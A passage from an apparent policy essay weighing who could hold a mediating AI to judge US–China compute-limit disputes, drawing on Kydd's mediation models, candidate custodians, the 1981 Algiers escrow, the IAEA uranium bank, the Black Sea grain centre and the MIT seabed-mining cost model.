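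Kydd's illustrative values show how strong the temptation to lie is. The holder has 60 per cent of what is in dispute and a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. The challenger is as likely to be bluffing as not, and the mediator's information is right 60 per cent of the time. If that information suggests a bluff, and the mediator says so and is believed, the holder offers the challenger 50 per cent and the risk of war is 20 per cent. If the mediator falsely warns of a fight, the offer rises to about 58 per cent and the risk falls to about 3 per cent. To report honestly both when the information suggests a bluff and when it suggests a fight, the mediator must care about the division roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as the holder does. A mediator who cares less exaggerates the danger, and one who cares more hides it.

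With the same numbers, an honest mediator does not make war less likely. Without a mediator, the holder offers 55 per cent and the risk of war is 12.5 per cent. With one, the risk is 20 per cent if the mediator reports a bluff and 5 per cent if it gives a warning. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is again 12.5 per cent. The holder still does better, because its offers fit the challenger more closely. Kydd's claim that mediation reduces conflict holds in his model mainly when the holder is so sure of a bluff that it would otherwise concede little or nothing.

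Evidence from past disputes is mixed. Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. He also cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which challengers did worse when the mediator was their ally, as the model predicts. But Kydd concedes that many of those mediators were great powers, which could have used threats and rewards. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues instead that biased mediation is relatively ineffective. Beber adds that the third parties most likely to settle a dispute are unlikely to take it on, which makes simple comparisons of past mediators hard to trust.

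Two other theories make bias look less essential. *Biased Mediation*, an undated paper, finds that parties who are very uncertain about each other will accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too great, and that this mediator then does as well as an unbiased one. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that a democratic government is more credible because it has more to lose by deceiving the parties, since its press is more likely to expose it. A custodian might therefore be more believable in a country with investigative journalists, whichever side it favoured.

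### When mediators build trust

Kydd came close to the opposite conclusion when he changed the problem from resolve to trust. In the working paper *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), two sides must each decide whether to keep an agreement or cheat, without knowing what the other will do. Some types would keep it if they expected the other side to, while others would cheat regardless. The mediator has some evidence about which type each side is and privately tells each about the other. As before, lying carries no direct penalty for the mediator, and it doesn't value honesty for its own sake.

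How much reassurance a government needs depends on what it could lose. Suppose it values a kept agreement at 1, values cheating a trusting partner at 0.9, and would lose 0.2 if the partner cheated. It will cooperate only if it thinks the partner is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate too. If it would lose 1 instead, that chance has to be at least 91 per cent. Handing over the activity logs of a national computing industry is probably closer to the second case.

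A mediator who only wants an agreement will vouch for everybody, so neither side can learn anything from its assurances. A mediator who favours one side will vouch for that side even when it expects that side to cheat. In a single encounter, both sides can believe only a mediator who would rather see no agreement than see either side exploit the other. Kydd calls this kind of mediator "exploitation averse". According to *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006), such a mediator must care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome and not be too averse to conflict.

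A mediator that expects to be hired again has another reason to be honest, because vouching for a party that cheats could end its career. This incentive can offset a limited amount of bias. In the working paper, Kydd suggests that the UN and the Scandinavian states might have it. Bill Clinton had a much weaker incentive at Camp David in 2000, because success would have brought him enormous rewards and he was unlikely to get another chance like it.

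The two models conflict less than they appear to. In 2003 Kydd considered mediators who favored one side or did not care about the outcome, but not mediators who wanted a compromise. He attributes other disagreements in this literature to differing definitions too. Robert Rauchhaus found that neutral mediators could be credible about resolve, but he defined a neutral mediator as one who wants an outcome between the two sides' offers. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam found that biased mediators were not credible, but the biased mediators in their model did not mind war.

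### Whether the models apply to a machine's custodian

A custodian that only runs the AI system has no private view of whether China trained a model. The system reads the logs, and if its weights and standing instructions are fixed, it will not change its answer to save the agreement. The premise that a mediator says whatever serves its interests therefore doesn't hold for the system, though it still holds for the people who made it. A developer that rewarded a model for getting users to agree could produce a mediator much like Kydd's peace-seeking one, which overstates each side's resolve to the other.

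In 2003, Kydd briefly considered the ideal mediators that economists had designed, and objected that such a mediator is "really an automaton, not an actor with preferences and beliefs". To get the parties to tell the truth, it must sometimes let talks fail even after it has learned enough to prevent a conflict. He thinks no human mediator who wanted peace could credibly promise to do that. Software could be built to do so credibly, provided that nobody can override it during a crisis.

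Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested a computer mediator in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020). Pairs of participants negotiated over a shared resource, and each knew privately whether they were strong or weak. If they fought, the resource shrank and their strength decided who got what was left. Some pairs sent messages directly to each other. Others sent confidential messages to the computer, which followed published rules that were optimal in theory and either recommended a division or refused to mediate. Participants were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to each other, but pairs who used it did not reach peace more often.

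Part of the explanation is that the computer sometimes had to keep a player uncertain about the opponent's strength. This works only if everyone is completely truthful, because if even a few players lie, others do better by rejecting some of the recommendations, and conflict rises sharply. The study also cites a theoretical result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that a mediator cannot improve on direct talks if the only thing each side hides is its own cost of fighting. A machine with no stake in the outcome might therefore make two governments more candid without bringing them closer to an agreement. A laboratory game with students and small payments is weak evidence about states, but it is one of very few direct tests.

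After a session, the custodian still has to tell both governments that the approved version ran, that nobody tampered with the machine and that the staff deleted the logs. Washington and Beijing can check some of this with hashes and tamper sensors. For the rest, the custodian is vouching for its own work and, indirectly, for each party's good behaviour at the site, so Kydd's trust model applies fairly well.

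A custodian that cares mainly about keeping the agreement alive is a poor choice. It would be tempted to report a doubtful session as clean, since admitting a fault might end the arrangement. This temptation would be strong for an organization created to run the mediator, because its budget and staff would depend on the mediator's success. A better custodian would rather announce a failed session than let either side receive a rigged finding, and would have other work to lose if it lied.

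The 2003 model suggests another arrangement, in which each government has its own custodian. Beijing would have little reason to believe an American ally that vouched for a finding of "breach", but it might believe Pakistan. Two co-custodians could watch the same machine, each reporting to the government it is close to. Like the Korean commission, this arrangement would probably fail if the two gave different accounts. It could work for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the hash of the weights matches, but would be much less useful for judging an ambiguous alarm.

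### A neutral state or an international organization

A neutral state can provide territory, police and a power supply, and its government can make a decision in a day, but the parties can retaliate against its whole economy. An international organization gives them fewer targets, mainly its budget and its members' cooperation. However, it has to borrow territory from a host state, and both parties are likely to be among its most powerful members.

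Membership may not be a drawback. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of civil wars that international organizations mediated between 1975 and 2004, finds that they rarely had a neutral relationship with the combatants. Organizations whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members had no interest in the conflict. Trade leverage also helped. Running a data centre is very different from mediating a civil war, and the leverage that helps push people towards a deal doesn't help a custodian read a log. But the finding about member states fits Kydd's point that caring about both sides can be better than caring about neither.

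Recent work casts doubt on whether a state custodian could stay unaligned in AI. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, argues that middle powers do not control computing power, model weights, or advanced AI systems, so their access depends on the policies of the great powers. A middle power can deal with both Washington and Beijing if they treat AI mainly as a product to sell, but if they treat it as a weapon and restrict access, it must choose a patron and show that it can guard the patron's secrets.

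The second possibility is awkward for the custodian of an American model. Washington would send the weights only to a state it trusted to keep them from China, and that trust would make Beijing trust the state less. Sealing the weights so that the custodian never sees them would ease this problem. The dependence on access that Leicht describes is also less serious for a custodian than for a middle power trying to build an industry, because both parties want the mediator to work and can agree to supply its machines. One of them could still threaten something else the custodian needs.

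Tran (2026) is more hopeful in *Brokerage in the Black Box*. Tran agrees that sustained non-alignment has become harder, because trade, finance and technology tie most states to both powers. But Tran argues that because nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, governments have to rely on audits and certificates, which gives influence to whoever runs a trusted certification scheme. Tran's main example of a state that works with both powers is Singapore, which has built its influence on AI standards, data centres and undersea cables. South Korea, a US ally that sent more than half its semiconductor exports to China in 2024, shows the limits of this approach. Its chipmakers relied on American exemptions to supply their Chinese factories, and in 2025 Washington signalled that it might revoke them.

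Certifying a system is a smaller role than holding one. Tran's three cases are also interpretations of what states did, and Tran does not claim to prove that the states' position caused their influence. Some of Singapore's strengths look like dependencies for a custodian, since the large data centres Tran counts among them belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### Four candidates

| Candidate | Legal neutrality | What Washington could withhold | What Beijing could withhold | A past test of acceptance |
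|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Permanent, recognized in 1815 | Chips, access to the American market | Access to the Chinese market | Russia refused it in 2022 |
| Singapore | None, but no formal alliance with either | Chips, cloud investment, military cooperation | Trade with its largest partner | Hosted the Trump–Kim summit in 2018 |
| IAEA | Does not apply | About a quarter of the regular budget | A smaller share of the budget | Iran suspended cooperation in 2025 |
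| United Nations | Does not apply | 22 per cent of the regular budget, its veto | About 20 per cent of the regular budget, its veto | Fought in Korea against China |

Switzerland has the strongest legal claim to neutrality and has long carried messages between enemies, but it is less independent than its reputation suggests. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, and that November it agreed to cut the rate to 15 per cent after Swiss companies promised large investments in America. Beijing could also easily object that the United States secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

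Singapore has good relations with both governments and has the engineers and data centres the job needs. Its weak point is chips, because American companies design the best ones and Washington can restrict their export. Singapore also imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022, so Beijing could not assume it would stay out of a future dispute over Taiwan. Its press is less free than Switzerland's, which matters if Crescenzi and colleagues are right about exposure.

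The IAEA is the only one of the four that already inspects sensitive sites routinely, and it has the kind of continuing reputation that is an advantage in Kydd's trust model. It would need a new mandate, because its statute concerns atomic energy. Its experience with Iran also shows that formal membership does not guarantee cooperation. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Tehran accused the agency's head of bias and suspended cooperation, although Iran remained a member. The United States and China would be even harder to discipline, since they have almost permanent seats on the agency's board.

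The United States and China can each veto the appointment of a UN Secretary-General, so anyone who holds the post was at least tolerable to both. Each can also block the Security Council from acting on a finding. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev once objected that there are neutral countries but no neutral men, and a UN custodian would have to answer that objection for every member of its staff. Trump's hostility to global regulation of AI makes the UN the least likely of the four candidates for now.

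Dividing custody between a neutral state and an international organization might work better than choosing one of them. The IAEA, or a new body modelled on it, could operate the system at a site in Switzerland, with the two parties paying equal shares several years in advance. Washington could then not stop the mediator by raising tariffs on Swiss watches, and a dispute over the agency's budget would not immediately shut the system down. However, both parties would have to accept two custodians, and either party could still end the arrangement by withdrawing its consent, as the UN Command did in 1956 with the neutral inspection teams in South Korea.

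## Past cases of third parties holding assets for rival states

Rival states have sometimes left valuable assets with a third party. Iran and the United States did so in January 1981, and the arrangement achieved its main purpose within two days. The IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019. Russia and Ukraine let a joint centre in Istanbul inspect grain ships during their war, until Russia withdrew after a year.

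### Iranian money at the Bank of England

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's property under American jurisdiction. In January 1981 Iran still held 52 Americans, and neither government would hand over what it held before the other did. Tehran radio said that Iran could not accept Carter's signature, or that of his successor, Ronald Reagan, as a guarantee, according to the *Iran Hostage Crisis Chronology of Events* (1981), which the US Congressional Research Service compiled from press reports. Algeria, which had been carrying messages between the two governments, arranged an exchange.

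Under the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the United States would send Iranian assets to a central bank that both sides accepted, to be held in escrow, where neither side could touch them until an agreed event occurred. The two governments chose the Bank of England, and the account was in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the account contained $7.955 billion in cash, securities and gold, Iran had to release the 52 hostages immediately. When Algeria certified that they had all left Iran safely, Algeria's central bank would tell the Bank of England to pay out.

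Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If Iran withdrew, the money would go back to the United States. If the United States gave notice but the hostages got out within the 72 hours, Iran would still be paid, so Washington could not cancel the deal while the planes were in the air. A mediating AI would need a similar rule, or a government that expected to lose could withdraw after handing over its logs but before hearing the result.

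Of the $7.955 billion, $3.667 billion went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans in which American banks had a share. The Bank of England kept another $1.418 billion for bank debts still in dispute, which left about $2.87 billion for Iran. The United States also agreed to transfer Iran's deposits at banks on American soil within six months. Half of that money would go to Iran and half into a fund to pay American claims, until the fund reached $1 billion.

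The United States and Iran completed the agreement early on 19 January, Washington time, but it nearly collapsed that day. Journalists in London reported that the Bank of England was missing a document from Iran's central bank. That evening Iran's chief negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, rejected an 11-page appendix that he said American bankers had added to make Iran give up some of its claims. Algerian diplomats apparently persuaded the Iranians that the appendix was neither new nor harmful. Algeria announced at 7 a.m. on 20 January that the money was in place. The hostages' plane took off at about 12:25 p.m., shortly after Reagan took the oath of office, and left Iranian airspace at about 2 p.m.

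Algeria had very little to judge. It only had to establish that 52 named people had left Iran, and they left on Algerian planes after six Algerian doctors had examined them. The Bank of England had even less to decide, since it only had to follow the instructions of Algeria's central bank. The Bank was not obviously neutral, because Britain was a close ally of the United States and Iran was holding four Britons on spying charges. Time magazine suggested that Iran would probably trust the Bank because the Bank had loudly protested when Washington froze the money. The Bank could neither choose who got the money nor invent a reason to keep it, so its sympathies mattered less than a judge's would have.

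Washington also had to restrain its own courts, because about 380 American companies had sued Iran and their cases tied up part of the money. In *United States-Iran Agreement on Release of the American Hostages*, Carter (1981) told Congress that he had used emergency powers to cancel legal claims on the assets and forbid new ones. The developer's home state could do something similar for a mediating AI, by barring its courts and agencies from demanding the custodian's copy or records. A later president could reverse such an order. The Reagan White House announced a review of the Iranian agreements on its first full day, but by then the hostages were free and Iran had kept its side of the bargain.

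Moving billions of dollars on a visible signal took a day or two, but part of the money remained unsettled for another six years because the agreement did not cover every outcome. Repaying the loans took less than the $3.667 billion set aside, partly because Iran had already paid some of the foreign banks directly. With interest, the leftover had reached $485 million by March 1986, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award No. ITL 63-A15 (I:G)-FT* (1986). Iran wanted it back at once, while the United States said that only negotiation could resolve the matter. The tribunal, a court of arbitration created by the 1981 agreement, reasoned that the United States could not simply keep the money. In 1987 the United States accepted the decision and returned about $454 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds*.

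### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear reactors run on fuel made from low-enriched uranium. A country that imports this uranium may worry that a supplier will cut it off for political reasons, and may then want to enrich its own, using technology that can also produce material for bombs. The IAEA's uranium bank is meant to weaken that argument for enrichment. It holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to power a large city for three years, according to The Astana Times, a Kazakh newspaper.

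The bank's uranium belongs to the IAEA and is stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen (Ust-Kamenogorsk), eastern Kazakhstan. The plant had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. Published accounts differ on who runs the bank. An IAEA announcement described it as "operated by Kazakhstan", while The Astana Times, citing the agency, wrote that the IAEA would operate and manage it. In practice, the plant seems to look after the cylinders while the agency decides who receives the uranium.

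The IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan took 13 years to set up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the first $50 million in 2006, with money from the investor Warren Buffett. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered a site in July 2011. The host state agreement, which set the legal terms for storing the IAEA's uranium in Kazakhstan, was not signed until 27 August 2015, according to the IAEA. The Central Asian news agency AKIpress (2019) reported that the storage building opened in 2017 and that the first uranium arrived in October 2019, when the IAEA declared the bank operational.

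Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank, has no ocean coast, so the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with both Russia and China. Having two routes makes it harder for either neighbour to cut off the bank alone. A data custodian would not need rail transit, but it would still depend on its neighbours for cables and electricity, and on other countries for spare parts.

Voluntary contributions of $150 million covered construction, the uranium and the first ten years of operation. NS Energy, a trade publication, lists the donors as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan. Because the donors paid in advance, the bank is protected until at least about 2029 if one of them changes its mind. Advance funding would be the easiest part of the arrangement to copy for an AI mediator, though the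 mediator would probably need much more money for chips and security.

A country can buy from the IAEA's uranium bank only as a last resort. The supply to one of its nuclear power plants must have been disrupted, and it must be unable to get uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means (IAEA, 2017). It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens its nuclear activities to IAEA inspection. The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed.

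Records show whether a country has a safeguards agreement, but the Director General would have to judge whether it is "unable" to buy uranium if a seller offered some at a ruinous price or on political conditions. Powerful members of the board might press for opposite answers. No country appears to have drawn on the bank so far. The bank may still be useful, because its existence may reassure buyers and discourage suppliers from cutting them off. But its record shows only that the IAEA can own and store a sensitive material in a willing country, not how well it would handle a contested release.

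### The grain ships in Istanbul

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. On 22 July, Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN agreed in Istanbul to open a route from three of the ports. They set up a Joint Coordination Centre, with staff from all four, to approve ships and inspect them on the way in and out. The inspectors checked, among other things, that ships bound for Ukraine were not carrying weapons.

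The centre controlled permission to use a sea route but never owned or stored any grain. The permission was valuable because Russia had promised not to attack ships that had it. Ships started sailing on 1 August, and by 27 August the centre had done its 100th inspection and passed a million tonnes of exports, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2022).

Inspections later slowed. Interfax (2023), a Russian news agency, reported that the centre inspected 186 inbound ships in September 2022, 89 in March 2023 and 22 in June. Over the same period, the number of ships leaving Ukrainian ports fell from 178 to 38. Exports fell from 3.93 million tonnes in March to 1.33 million in May, then rose to 2.02 million in June. Ukraine accused Russian inspectors of deliberately delaying ships, which Russia denied. Because all four delegations had to approve each ship, any of them could slow traffic without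 formally breaking the agreement.

Russia also had a reason to delay. It wanted Western governments and banks to remove obstacles to its own exports of food and fertilizer, and it could repeat these demands every few months, when the agreement came up for renewal. As of 15 July 2023, the centre had approved no new ships since 27 June, and 29 applications were waiting (United Nations, 2023). Two days later Russia refused to extend the agreement, which ended the centre's work.

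Although the two governments were at war, the route carried 32.8 million tonnes of food on about 1,000 voyages in just under a year. UN News' *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* (2023) lists 45 destination countries.

Russia had also suspended its participation once before, in late October 2022, after an attack on its fleet at Sevastopol. The other three parties kept inspecting ships and sending them through, and Russia came back within days. This is some evidence for letting two key holders act without the third, since a boycott is less tempting when the work goes on anyway. In July 2023, however, Moscow also withdrew its promise of safe passage, which the other parties could not replace by voting in Istanbul. Ukraine eventually reopened its own route along the western coast of the Black Sea, but Washington would have no such alternative if Beijing withheld its logs.

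### Escrow and judgement

The table compares these arrangements with a mediating AI that rules on the disputed computing run.

| | Algiers escrow | Uranium bank | Istanbul centre | Mediating AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the third party held | Cash, gold and securities | Up to 90 tonnes of uranium | Permission to use a sea route | A model and secret evidence |
| Who could release or stop it | Algeria could release; either party could withdraw before that | IAEA Director General | Any of the four delegations | The key holders |
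| What the third party had to judge | Whether 52 people had left Iran | Whether a buyer had no other source | Whether a ship's cargo and crew met the rules | Whether the logs show a breach |
| How it ended | Completed in two days, apart from disputed sums | Still open, apparently unused | Russia refused to renew it | Not yet tried |

The Algiers escrow is the clearest success, and both governments could check its release condition themselves. Algeria's certificate that the hostages were free triggered the payment, but Washington could confirm their release by meeting the plane. If Algeria had lied, both governments would have known within hours. In the disputed computing run, Washington would consult the mediating AI because it could not see what the Chinese chips had done. The AI's finding would be its only information on that question, and an error might never come to light.

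An inspector can easily check whether a grain ship is carrying weapons, but the Istanbul centre still stalled because Russia gained more from delay than from a finished inspection. In the hostage negotiations, by contrast, Iran and the United States both wanted to finish before Reagan took office. Like Russia, Beijing might prefer an unresolved case to either answer, especially if the suspected training run had already produced its model.

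The escrowed assets were also worth the same no matter who had produced them. According to Time, American officials moved Iran's gold by relabelling some 4,000 bars in Manhattan as the Bank of England's, while the Bank relabelled an equal amount in London as American. The gold Iran was owed therefore never had to cross the Atlantic. Uranium is nearly as interchangeable. The IAEA bought its stock from a French company and from Kazakhstan's state uranium company, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a sample is without knowing who made it. But two AI models with the same scores on every public test might still reach different conclusions from the same logs, so replacing an American model with a Chinese one could change the finding.

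The Algiers arrangement was also short. About a day and a half passed between the signing and the hostages' departure, so neither government had much time to put pressure on the Bank of England or Algeria. The uranium bank has no end date, but uranium keeps well and the bank may never have to make a decision. An AI that monitored a limit on computing would have to make decisions for as long as the agreement lasted, through changes of government in Washington and probably several generations of models.

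The parties could shorten the term by setting up custody for a single dispute and destroying the system afterwards, which would give either party little time to capture the custodian or the host state. But they would have to agree on a model and a site while already accusing each other, and the Iranian case nearly collapsed over an appendix. They would do better to agree on both in advance and start the system only when a dispute arises. The model would then be older, and a custodian left idle for years might let its skills and security decline.

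The AI also differs from the gold held in escrow in a more basic way, because in the disputed run it would have Algeria's job of deciding whether the condition had been met. In 1981 both governments trusted Algeria to do this because of its conduct over months of talks and because they could check its answer. The precedents therefore support the second premise of the argument for custody, that a third party can take an asset out of one side's control, but they offer little evidence that the other side would then believe what the asset produced.

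### Would yes-or-no findings be enough?

A supporter of custody could reply that this comparison is unfair to a mediating AI with a narrow role. If the system may answer only "breach", "no breach" or "not enough evidence", its finding is much like Algeria's certificate. The parties could agree beforehand what each answer would trigger. For instance, a deposit might go to China on a finding of "no breach" and to the United States on a finding of "breach". The custodian would only have to carry out the instruction, as the Bank of England did.

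Limiting the model's answer to a word would make the custodian's job more like escrow, since it would have no advice to interpret and few chances to favour anybody. But before answering "breach", the model would still have to judge whether the chips were working in step, whether that meant training or a large test, and whether several smaller runs counted as one. The parties would not see these steps, which may make the finding harder to trust, since Beijing could not tell which one had gone wrong.

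The reply works for some questions. If the agreement limits the number of calculations on a certain set of chips, and reliable devices record every calculation, finding a breach only requires addition. Each government could read and rerun the few hundred lines of code that did the sum. A custodian could then act almost exactly like an escrow agent, but nobody would need an AI model, so the question of who had built it would not arise. There is less reason to use a mediating AI the more closely the task resembles escrow.

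A mediating AI may be most useful for searches that are long but whose results are easy to check. The model could go through millions of lines of logs and identify, for example, a forty-hour period when 20,000 chips exchanged data in the pattern of a training run. Human assessors from both governments could then examine the logs from that period inside the sealed facility, and China could offer an innocent explanation, so neither side would have to rely on the model alone to establish a breach. The assessors would see some of China's secrets, but far fewer than if they had read all the logs.

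This works only for a finding of "breach", because the model can point to evidence. "No breach" means that the model found nothing, and a biased model could have overlooked a violation. An American model suits the disputed run because Beijing would distrust only a finding of "breach", which the assessors can check, and Washington has little reason to fear that an American model would overlook a Chinese violation. If Beijing accused the United States, the same model would be a poor choice, because Beijing would distrust a finding of "no breach" and the assessors would have nothing to examine. The parties might therefore do better to keep two models in custody, one from each country, and always use the accuser's.

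## Analytical software built by one side and used by an international body

A computer model's answers depend on its makers' assumptions, but governments have used such models in negotiations anyway. In the late 1970s, developing countries used an American cost model to negotiate over seabed mining. European governments later used a model from an institute in neutral Austria to share out cuts in sulphur pollution. The IAEA has analysed nuclear programmes with software from Palantir, an American company, and critics attacked the agency for this in 2025. These are the closest precedents for a mediating AI built by one party's company.

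### The MIT model of seabed mining

Manganese nodules are lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the "common heritage of mankind". *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation* (Kikugawa, 1999) describes the split that followed. Many developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77, wanted a strong international authority, and some wanted it to do the mining itself. The industrial countries, whose companies were developing the mining technology, preferred a weak body that would register claims or issue licences.

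By the late 1970s, the conference had to decide how much a mining company should pay this authority. Nobody had mined nodules commercially, so nobody knew how much profit there would be to share. Mati Pal, the UN official who was secretary of the negotiating group on the subject, described the problem in a talk published as *Financial Arrangements* (1979). If the payments were too low, the developing countries would get little from a resource that belonged to everybody, and if they were too high, those countries would get nothing because no company would mine.

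A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. D. Nyhart had built a computer model of a deep ocean mining venture. According to a library record of Nyhart (1978), *A cost model of deep ocean mining and associated regulatory issues*, the team prepared it for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The acknowledgements in Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues (1982), *Toward Deep Ocean Mining in the Nineties*, also list the Law of the Sea Office of the US State Department as a sponsor. The United States, a party to the negotiation, was therefore paying for the model, partly through the office that dealt with the treaty.

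Doelling describes the program in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (1978). A user entered facts about a mine, such as water depth and distance to port. The program calculated the pumping power, pipe size and number of ships needed, then what these would cost and when the company would have to pay. It subtracted these costs, taxes and interest from the expected sales of nickel, copper and cobalt to give the venture's cash flow for each year.

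The model calculated the internal rate of return from the cash flow. A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, so investors discount future money by some percentage a year. The internal rate of return is the discount rate at which the money coming in is worth as much as the money going out. In the MIT team's standard case, a company invested $493 million in ships and plant, spent about $100 million a year on operations and sold $258 million of metal a year. The project was worth $36 million at a discount rate of 16 per cent and lost $24 million at 20 per cent. Its internal rate of return was 18.14 per cent.

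The model used almost 200 input values, and Doelling writes that users could easily change them. The team made more than three-quarters of its cost estimates independently of the four mining consortia, although people from the consortia reviewed drafts, as did banks, other technical schools, NOAA and the US Bureau of Mines. Going by Doelling's list of reviewers, Americans checked this American model, and no developing country or UN body took part.

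### Why the developing countries could use it

A delegate who distrusted an assumption in the model could change it and run the model again. The MIT team had done this more than a hundred times. A 25 per cent fall in revenue cut the return by about nine percentage points, and a similar fall in the price of nickel alone cut it by about five. A two-year delay after the company had spent its money cut the return from 18.14 to 12.95 per cent. If the company borrowed nothing, instead of half of what it needed, the return was 15.41 per cent. Most of the other variables the team tried changed the return by about one percentage point or less.

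Delegates could use these results to decide which points were worth arguing about. An Indian or Tanzanian official who suspected the Americans of inflating the cost of pipes could find out in an afternoon that this cost hardly mattered and the price of nickel mattered a great deal. The United States did not control the price of nickel, and any government could forecast it.

The standard result, a return of 18 per cent, also did not obviously favour the country that had paid for it. A participant in the discussion after Pal's talk pointed out that a US Treasury bill then paid about 10 per cent with no risk, and that investors in risky ventures often hoped for 25 or 30 per cent. Developing countries could therefore use the result to argue that the companies could afford to pay, and the companies could use it to argue the opposite.

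The alternative was to rely on what the companies said. Another participant had heard that when miners told the conference the most they could pay, they had already subtracted 28 per cent for taxes at home. He did not know whether this was true, and the Canadian panelist who replied could not tell him. Users of the MIT model could look up and change its assumptions about tax rules.

People on the American side also took the model's findings to the other delegations. Quaker and Methodist groups that followed the conference organised informal seminars where delegates could question the MIT team. In August 1979, James Sebenius, who worked for the American delegation, and Lance Antrim, one of the model's builders, circulated an informal analysis of a Norwegian proposal on payments.

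Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined this case and three others in which analytic models were used in complicated policy negotiations. He concluded that a model that appears "independent and credible" can act much like a human mediator, helping the parties understand the problem, shaping the agenda and suggesting deals that benefit both. A negotiator can also be "convinced" by a calculation without "conceding" to an opponent, which is easier to explain at home. Sebenius had worked for the delegation whose country built the model, so his account probably gives it as much credit as it deserves.

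Pal mentioned the MIT model only once, for its finding that a company earns a higher return if it borrows more. He took this as evidence against using a single rate of return for everyone, because companies borrow different amounts and judge risks differently. The Group of 77 thought that dealing with an authority representing all nations would be safer than dealing with an unstable government, while the miners thought that an untried authority might be riskier, and no program could settle that disagreement. According to Pal, the chairman of the negotiating group, Ambassador Tommy Koh of Singapore, preferred open political bargaining to "pseudo-objective solutions". Pal also noted that most of the people offering supposedly objective measures were from the industrial countries and the mining companies.

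### From the model to the treaty

The dispute over payments was largely about timing. A fee that a company pays before it has earned anything lowers its return much more than the same sum paid later out of profits. Pal reported that delegates had come to accept that early payments would be quite minor compared with later ones, which had not been clear a year or two before. He did not say what had persuaded them, but the MIT results on delay and cash flow supported the same conclusion.

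The convention that the conference adopted in 1982 let a company choose between two payment schemes. The first was a single charge on the value of the metal, at 5 per cent in the first ten years of production and 12 per cent afterwards. It was mainly for the socialist countries, which did not calculate profits in the Western way. The second combined a smaller charge with a share of the company's mining profits, and that share rose with the company's actual return. In the early years it was 35 per cent of the profits that represented a return below 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of those that represented a return above 20 per cent.

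The MIT figures show why a company might prefer the second scheme. On sales of $258 million, a 12 per cent charge is $31 million, or about 20 per cent of what is left after operating costs. If sales fall by a quarter, the charge takes 25 per cent of what is left. The authority's share therefore grows as the business gets worse, whereas a payment based on profits would fall with them.

The sliding scale also meant that the delegates did not have to agree on a forecast. An optimist who expected the authority to collect 50 per cent and a pessimist who expected 35 could sign the same text. The delegates needed the model only to explore what a formula would do under different conditions. Its forecasts were probably wrong, but they did not have to be accurate for this purpose. In *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1984), Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues put the capital cost at $1,121 million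 and the standard return at 9.21 per cent. The new study covered more and calculated the return differently, so its results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. But the team admitted that "no one knows with confidence" what such a project would cost.

A mediating AI's mistakes would have more serious consequences in the disputed computing run, where it would have to say what had already happened. The parties could still copy part of this approach by making the consequences of a finding depend on later evidence. A finding of "breach" might require China to pay a deposit, which it would get back if a later inspection cleared it.

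This is the best example of rivals accepting one side's software, but the model did not keep its home state, the United States, in the agreement. The Reagan administration objected to much of the seabed regime, including its production limits and technology-sharing rules, and refused to sign the convention. Sebenius had warned that models may prove irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. The 1994 agreement, which brought most industrial countries into the convention, set aside the detailed payment scheme that the model had helped to shape. No company had yet paid under it.

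The International Seabed Authority, which the convention created, has since had to work out payments again. *Development of an Economic Model* (MIT Materials Systems Laboratory, 2022) states that the authority itself contracted the laboratory to study how different payment systems would affect both the authority and the miners. The model still came from an American university, but this time the international body was the customer and could decide what the laboratory studied.

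ISA (2022) also compares the results of several models, including one from a Chinese university and one from the German economics ministry. The reviewers could not open the Chinese model, but its owners filled in a standard data template and answered all of the reviewers' further questions. This is a weaker check than running the model, since the reviewers had to take the answers on trust. But it shows that reviewers can compare a closed model with others if everyone has to report the same quantities.

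### An acid-rain model from neutral Austria

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened in 1972 in Laxenburg, near Vienna, so that scientists from East and West could work on shared problems during the Cold War. Its members were national scientific organisations, mostly academies, and the American and Soviet academies were the largest contributors. Its first director was an American, Howard Raiffa, and the first chairman of its council was a Soviet official, Jermen Gvishiani.

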